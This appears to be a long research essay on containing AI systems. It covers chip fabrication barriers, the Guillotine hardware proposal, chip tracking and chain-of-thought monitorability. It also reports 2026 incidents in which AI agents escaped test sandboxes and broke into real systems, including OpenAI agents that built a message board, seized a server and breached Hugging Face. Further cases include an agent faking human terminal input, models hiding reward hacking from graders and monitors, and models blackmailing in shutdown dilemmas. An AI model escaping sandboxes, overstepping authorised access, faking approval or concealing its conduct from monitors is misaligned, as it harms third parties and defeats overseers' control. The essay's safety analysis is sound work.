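An AI could hardly build a rival to the existing chip supply chain in secret. After tape-out, a factory has to make expensive masks and process silicon wafers through hundreds of steps. Somebody then has to package the chips, mount them on circuit boards and install them. Dorschel and colleagues note that most chip designers no longer own an advanced factory, because few could afford the equipment or reproduce the expertise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Taiwan as central to AI chip production. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of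 the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

Manufacturing also takes time. Hickey's AI agents produced the first version of their processor design, along with a compiler and other software, in about a week. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip on 12 May 2027, about nine months after Hickey first submitted the design.

People have several chances to stop a dangerous design during this time, but a company in a hurry for a faster chip may not use them. The factory's staff would check whether they could manufacture the chip, and the buyer's staff would check its speed, but neither would necessarily check whether it could help the AI escape containment. The need for fabrication is therefore a strong barrier to an AI acting alone, but it offers little protection when people want the chip the AI has designed.

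Human approval can also be less secure than it looks. Hickey personally carried out the project's seven irreversible acts, such as purchases and submissions. But Hickey also audited the project's records to measure human working time, and found that 11 hours and 50 minutes of activity labelled as human had come from an AI agent. The agent had sent prompts to other agents' terminals, which looked the same in the records as a person typing. Hickey reports no purchase or submission made this way, but an AI with access to the terminal may be able to fake approval if typed text is the only sign of it.

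Reconfigurable chips such as FPGAs could let an AI make new circuits without a factory. Thompson's program could turn a new design into a working circuit almost instantly, and Design Conductor 2.0, the agent from the startup Verkor, put a whole accelerator on an FPGA. FPGAs are generally slower and use more power than chips made for one purpose, so they wouldn't give an AI a cheap replacement for a data centre, but they could give it a circuit that its overseers had not planned for. Overseers should therefore treat an AI's ability to reprogram an FPGA as access to a small chip factory.

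### Would robots and automated factories change this?

Machines already do most of the wafer handling in advanced chip factories, while people maintain the equipment, deal with problems and decide what to make. Robots that could also do the maintenance would replace some of the people who might notice something odd. They would have less effect on production time, because each wafer would still have to go through the same physical and chemical processes. The factory would also still need chemicals, spare parts and electricity from elsewhere.

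Automating decisions would weaken containment more than automating physical work. If software could order a chip, pay for it, schedule its production and direct robots to install it, an AI that controlled the software could turn a design into a working machine without persuading anyone. The AI would still have to wait for the factory to make the chip, but the delay would give people time to intervene only if they were monitoring the process.

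Suppose five people in the supply chain each have a 0.3 chance of spotting a dangerous order. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.83. If automation leaves only one of them, the chance falls to 0.3. The real drop might be smaller because the five would probably see the same reassuring paperwork and so would not judge independently. Factory owners could limit the drop by keeping a few approvals that need a person to be physically present, especially before tape-out and before installation.

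### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), the most detailed proposal for containing an AI at the hardware level, describes a computer with two sets of processor cores, one to run the AI and the other to run the hypervisor that supervises it. On an ordinary cloud computer, a hypervisor and the programs it supervises can take turns on the same cores, and traces left in shared circuits can reveal what the hypervisor is doing. In Guillotine, the hypervisor's cores have their own memory, and no wires connect the AI's cores to that memory.

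The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI's cores, read and change their memory, or cut their power. The AI can't operate a network card or graphics processor directly. Instead, one of its cores writes a request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core decides whether to carry it out.

Some of the measures target self-improvement. The hardware prevents the AI's cores from creating new executable code or altering existing code. Guillotine machines reject connections from one another, so that AIs can't work together to improve themselves. Inspectors would also check regularly that no technician had added hardware at an AI's suggestion.

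The design has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the AI communicates normally, under supervision.
2. **Probation:** the supervisors restrict its communication or record more of it.
3. **Severed:** the AI can't communicate, but its cores stay on for examination.
4. **Offline:** all the cores lose power, and the system disconnects the cables.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them.
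6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines.

Seven administrators control the level. They can make it stricter with three votes but need five to relax it. An AI would therefore need to persuade five of them to gain more freedom. It would also need five to block a stricter level, because if it persuaded only four, the other three could still impose one. If the control console and the hypervisor's cores lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

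Guillotine is only a proposal, and it assumes that its chips are sound. Before loading an AI, the console checks that the machine contains genuine Guillotine hardware, but a genuine chip with a design flaw would pass. If the AI had helped design the hypervisor's cores, a hidden flaw could give it access to the supervisor's memory or keep the regular contact signals going after the supervisor had failed. Separate memory may also fail to isolate the cores completely. In Thompson's experiment, cells with no connecting wires affected each other, and processor cores in the same machine might affect each other through a shared power supply.

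The proposal could still work if AI designed the chips that run the AI and people designed the supervising cores. Most of the commercial benefit would come from faster chips for running the AI, so the supervising cores could be slower and simpler. People could then design them without AI, prove more about them and keep using the same version for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a related case for using separate hardware to check whether countries follow rules on AI. When one chip both runs an AI and checks how people use it, tighter security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip, which its maker has commercial reasons to resist.

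Even with this division, the supervising cores would have to manage AI-designed hardware that nobody fully understood, and they might misread its behaviour. A person can cut a cable by hand, so that safeguard depends much less on the chips, but somebody has to notice that it is necessary.

### Would chip tracking survive AI-designed chips?

Governments might also want to know where powerful chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location features to chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware. Their main aim is to keep AI chips away from terrorists and hostile states. The same measures could help people find hardware that an AI had acquired without permission.

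The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking to combat smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed this.

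One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 km away. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. The method fails if another device can answer in the chip's place, so the chip's identifying code must stay secret. If an AI designed the circuit that stores the code, the people tracking the chip would have to trust the AI's work.

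A law that regulates chips by type or performance might also miss an unusual new chip that runs a particular AI very well but scores poorly on standard measures. Regulators would then need to learn about new designs before factories made them, which is another reason to have people review designs at tape-out.

Shipment records and physical inspections are more robust because they don't rely on anything inside the chip. But in the committee's March 2026 version of the bill, inspections are only one of several options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

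## How well have digital barriers held against current models?

Physical barriers need someone on site to cut a cable or inspect a chip, but a developer can put a sandbox around every test it runs. Current models therefore meet digital barriers most often, and in 2026 several of these barriers failed. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real computer systems they were not supposed to access.

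Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer gives a model a practice target to attack. To find out the most the model can do, the developer turns off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. If the sandbox fails, a model that has been told to attack something has access to real networks.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a test in which OpenAI asks AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they escaped through that server.

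The first signs came during training in May. On 8 May an agent that needed online files to fill in a spreadsheet tried and failed to reach the internet through the server. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May some agents had got online, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of both the message board and the internet access.

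In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got online again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

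The agents then looked for the answers to their test, guessing that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems using login details that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in the systems themselves. They ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, some of which belonged to its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, but it had to rebuild a whole cluster of its machines.

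Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. It began to suspect its own agents only on 20 July, after an alarm on 19 July prompted an investigation. The alarm came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet and ten weeks after their first attempt to get out. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

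The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Their behavior resembles Babcock and colleagues' example of the AI playing *Super Mario Brothers*.

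Training had made the behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent used a flaw to copy a program it was supposed to recreate, and was rewarded for the result. An internal OpenAI research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. During one of its training runs, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often.

### Anthropic's four incidents

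OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents had the same origin. An outside partner had built tests in which a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes what each model did:

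| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
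| An internal research model | It broke into accounts at unrelated organisations, then stopped when it realised that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. Nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed the records, which for Opus 4.6 took about seven months.

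Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models. AISI reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The test therefore had no network barrier for the model to breach, and the model exceeded only what it had permission to do.

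### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Meta's incident was much like Anthropic's. A model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test and left it with internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google has confirmed that its Gemini AI entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that it entered three companies' systems in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

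In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These cases are a minimum, since the public knows only about the escapes that developers or victims found and reported. Anthropic needed two searches to find all four of its own, and other developers may not have searched as widely.

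### Faulty tests or misbehaving models?

People disagree about whether to blame the tests or the models. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar blames the tests. McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment, that the same lesson applies to the Anthropic cases, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. A good deal of evidence supports this view. The partner's mistake gave Claude a connection it should not have had, and the instructions did not specify where it should stop. OpenAI set its agents tasks that no model had ever solved and let them work on them for a very long time.

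The second view is that the models knew or should have known where the boundary was, and crossed it anyway. Anthropic has moved towards this view. In July it said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

The change came partly from an experiment on Mythos 5. Researchers edited the evidence available to the model and restarted it from points partway through the incident. If it had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm to real people or systems, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5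 saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the task. They were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but it kept going in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it was much less likely to proceed.

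Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond its assigned task. A developer has an interest in finding this about its own model, but the September assessment was harsher than the July one, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to staff and records for an independent investigation.

More worryingly, OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, and it found little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers. Deceiving the system that checks its work is still some way short of an AI hiding an escape from its overseers.

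Neither view fits every case. The Claude models and Meta's model used an opening that people had left by mistake. At OpenAI, network controls blocked an agent from accessing the internet, and the agent found a way round them. A faulty set-up can explain why there was a flaw to exploit, but not why the agent tried to get round the controls after they blocked it. Recklessness in pursuit of a task explains both kinds of case, without requiring any hostility towards the developers.

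What developers should fix depends on which of the two views is right. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests properly. But if the models are reckless, the next configuration mistake will probably lead to another break-in, so developers need both better isolation and better training.

Some evidence suggests that training and instructions can help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions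 and tools used in its public products.

However, newer models are not always more restrained. In September AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had. The tendency to make such attacks can evidently rise or fall from one model to the next, while hacking ability has so far mostly increased.

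### The UK institute's network tests

AISI measures that ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges had a deliberate weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one did not. The testers told the models to take control of the research section of the network and gave them no other guidance.

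Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The table compares them with an older OpenAI model and with the first model to finish one of the institute's easier ranges, a result the institute reported in April.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small and weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
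| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

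Besides trying known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attackers. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to an attack in progress. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models better access than the testers had intended, which let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

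That error makes the result less impressive as a measure of the models' skill, but it shows how containment can fail. Security specialists spent months on a network built to be hard to attack and still left an opening by mistake. The Anthropic and Meta incidents also began with configuration mistakes. A digital barrier that depends on nobody making a mistake is unlikely to hold for long against a model that can search for openings for 15 hours at a cost of $168.

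The absence of defenders matters more, because a good security team might well have noticed and stopped an attack that lasted 15 hours. How much a team would help depends on how people react to alarms, and in June people at OpenAI allowed the test to continue.

Breaking into a company's network is also a different task from breaking out of a sandbox. The models on Zero Energy started from a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network they were attacking, and a contained AI might not have such a machine. But sandboxes and company networks depend on many of the same kinds of software, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had to get past both.

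Other measurements confirm that the ability is growing quickly. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

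GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, was also one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July. It played a smaller part than the research model and could use discoveries that other agents had posted. Although it could not get through a hardened network by itself, it helped a group of agents do serious damage on a real network.

### OpenAI's containment changes

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the software server from its research sandboxes and, at first, blocked all outgoing network access from the sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it.

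In August, OpenAI slowed its work on new models and paused some reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards models for successful results) for two weeks. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model can meet that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its December results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

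These measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new arrangements. Frontier models now train without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

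In its technical report, OpenAI says that research systems change so fast that human error can make a secure set-up insecure within days or weeks. Continual testing addresses this problem and should be good at catching the kind of mistake that exposed Anthropic's tests. Its weakness is that OpenAI has to trust its strongest models to report what they find.

Training without live internet access removes the most direct route to the outside, but it could make agents more likely to try other routes. The agents that first probed the server in May did so because their tasks required files that the sandbox blocked. If OpenAI cuts off the internet but keeps such tasks, more agents will face problems they can't solve by permitted means.

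The main problem in July was the eleven days between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm, which the 35-second halt would not have shortened. A fast halt helps only once someone has decided to use it, and in June the on-call staff traced an alarm to the right test but decided to let the test continue. Better monitoring and clearer rules about when to stop would probably have prevented more of the damage.

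OpenAI also concluded that it needs several overlapping, independent barriers. Its old setup had the common cause of failure discussed earlier, because one server supplied software to many sandboxes, carried the agents' messages and gave them a route to the internet. Many of the sandboxes also used the same login details for that server.

### Did the escapes require new hardware or architectures?

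No model in these incidents needed a new chip or architecture. The models got out using the machines their developers had provided, either by finding and exploiting software flaws or through openings that people had left. A developer who relied on design ability as the warning sign would have had no warning in 2026. Digital containment may therefore fail well before any AI can design hardware or architectures that would make it harder to contain.

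The evidence counts more against the sandboxes that developers were using than against digital containment in general. Several of those sandboxes had basic mistakes, and OpenAI's let many agents share one vulnerable server. Nobody has yet shown that current models can escape from a carefully isolated system with alert people watching, but the result on Zero Energy makes it harder to be confident that they can't.

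The OpenAI case does support one premise of the main argument, that a new design may not fit the assumptions behind its containment. OpenAI's researchers trained a model to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, then tested it behind controls based on an older understanding of the threat. People made that change, but an AI that speeds up model development could cause the same mismatch more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of model arrives every six months and people take two months to adapt the containment. The containment is then out of date a third of the time. If AI halves the interval and people work no faster, it is out of date two thirds of the time.

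These failures also make physical containment more important. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, the sandbox was connected, directly or through other machines, to a network that led to the internet, and only software or correct configuration was supposed to keep the model off it. Without a physical connection, neither a server flaw nor a wrong setting could have let the models out by these routes. Working without a connection would be less convenient for developers, because their agents could no longer fetch software or files when they needed them. Developers would also depend more on the hardware, which an AI able to design chips could weaken.

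## Could new architectures weaken cognitive containment?

Investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face incident, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, says in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), a *Fortune* article. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it answers or acts. Reading it is a form of cognitive containment, because it limits what the model can think unobserved. This containment depends partly on how transformers work, so an AI that invented a different architecture might remove it without tampering with its sandbox or cables.

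### Why overseers can partly read today's models

A transformer chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by passing long lists of numbers up through a stack of layers, each of which does some calculation on them. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack as part of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore argues that any long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point.

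A model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down. By writing 1,000 tokens, it can carry out up to 100,000 steps in a row, but still no more than 100 between one token and the next. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these tokens and flag anything suspicious.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning, which applies to hard tasks, from its tendency to do so even when it doesn't need to. Only the need gives much protection against a model that is trying to hide something, and that protection is incomplete. The incriminating part of the reasoning may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down, and some harmful acts require little reasoning. A model could also give words private meanings, although current models learn from human text and mostly use words as people do.

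Chain-of-thought monitoring is imperfect, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that it can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions. Models that cheat have often written "Let's hack" or something equally plain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble changing how they reasoned in writing when told to, which is another reason for optimism.

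That reassurance didn't last long. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at release because the test didn't exist yet. Its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to.

### Reasoning in numbers

A different architecture could let a model reason without writing out its steps. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described Coconut, a method in which a model takes the list of numbers from its last layer and uses it directly as its next input, instead of turning it into a word. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and critics often call the result "neuralese".

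Lists of numbers are attractive because they can hold more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers has room for 80,000. A list of numbers can also keep several possibilities open, whereas a word tends to commit the model to one next step.

Coconut had mixed results in Hao's tests. On puzzles that required planning a route through a web of logical statements, a small model answered 97% of questions correctly with Coconut and 77.5% when it reasoned in words. Coconut also took less than a third as many steps. On school-level maths problems, the model got about 34% right with Coconut and 43% when it reasoned in words.

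A milder method is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, which sends the numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes each token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a 2025 Google study of such models. On several reasoning tasks, a model with *k* layers looped *L* times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers, with fewer weights. Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Its scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes steeply, as it looped more, up to about the computation a model with 50 billion weights would use.

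The two methods differ greatly in how much reasoning they hide from overseers. In the 100-layer example, looping through the stack twice lets the model take 200 steps between tokens instead of 100. Full latent reasoning would let it take all 100,000 steps without producing any text that overseers could read.

People could still try to read a model's internal numbers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting, from a small model's unfinished reasoning, whether its reply to a harmful request would be safe. On one set of requests, an AI monitor that read the text was right 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A simple statistical probe that read the internal numbers was right 71% of the time, and it also did better than the monitor on two other sets.

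So overseers could still monitor a model whose reasoning was no longer in words. But a probe detects only what it was built to detect, and its builders need labelled examples of the behaviour they are worried about. Text can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. The translation would be hard to check, since a fluent one could be wrong and there would be no original text to compare it with.

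### Does any leading model reason this way?

Nobody has shown that a leading model does its extended reasoning in numbers. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that one technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, and Kahn reports that OpenAI used it in part of the model, where it also saves computing power.

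The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several experts told *Fortune* they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, were at most about twice as deep as GPT-4. If so, Astra is like the 200-step model in the example and still has to write out any long reasoning. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the details of the architecture as rumour and asked whether looping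 hides reasoning at all.

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. But the architecture may not be the main reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that ordinary progress in the first stage of training, as well as some architectural changes, improves what a model can do without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

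draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects similar evidence. The better a model is at predicting text after its first stage of training, the more it can later do without visible reasoning. Astra might well have become harder to read if OpenAI had kept the old architecture.

An AI that designed architectures could weaken cognitive containment further without wanting privacy. Automated searches usually score candidate architectures on performance and efficiency, and looping can improve both. People could add readability to the score, but the search might then find designs that only look readable. These searches have not yet produced a replacement for the transformer.

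### Google's training accident

A mistake at Google shows how this can happen without any change to a model's architecture. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting the reward without properly doing the task.

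Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the figures. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words associated with hacking, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

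In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The hack still earned a reward and only writing about it was penalised, so training favoured hacking without mentioning it.

Some accidents of this kind do less damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally let graders see chains of thought, Anthropic while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that OpenAI's mistake did not make its models harder to monitor. The damage may depend on how directly the grading rewards a model for leaving something out of its chain of thought.

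A model's reasoning can also become harder to read when training doesn't grade its content. Anwar and colleagues made one model's reasoning less readable just by rewarding shorter answers. They also reproduced an experiment with a customer-service model that had already been trained to conceal product defects. The model learned from documents that a monitor was reading its reasoning and that the model might be shut down if caught. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, but the model began to write less openly about what it was doing.

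Their main result is more hopeful. They trained such models to write reasoning that reveals more about what they do next. One coding model had learned to hide its cheating so well that a monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, with few extra false alarms, and the model hacked in 27% of attempts instead of 86%. This is a large improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. The training also works only on models that reason in words, so it would not help with an architecture that doesn't write out its reasoning.

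The choice of architecture therefore deserves more caution than training, where developers can sometimes undo a mistake by going back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them before adopting an architecture without a readable chain of thought.

### The successor problem

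An AI that designs a new architecture generally can't reuse its own weights in it, so the successor needs new ones. The limits and aims that developers trained into the first AI are stored in its weights, and the successor won't have them unless somebody trains them into it too.

Like the semantic tripwires discussed earlier, many inspection tools won't work on a successor with a new architecture. A probe, for instance, reads particular numbers in particular layers, which the successor may not have. A chain-of-thought monitor still works as long as the successor writes its reasoning down. Behavioural tests carry over best because they need only a task and a way to watch the result. But they reveal the least about why a system behaved well, and a capable system may recognise them as tests.

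Anthropic's work on Claude is the best evidence on whether aims can be passed on, and it is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the figure fell to about 3%.

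The researchers also tried a less obvious remedy, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this did as much good as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations, which the blackmail test did not cover, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training.

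Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) also helped. Combined with stories about AIs behaving well, these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. All this material is text, so a successor with a new architecture could in principle learn from it too.

A new kind of model might not learn the same thing. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and say that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which showed that some methods generalise better than others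 but not that any of them generalises reliably. If good behaviour often fails to carry over from one situation to another in the same model, it would be rash to assume that it will carry over to a new kind of model.

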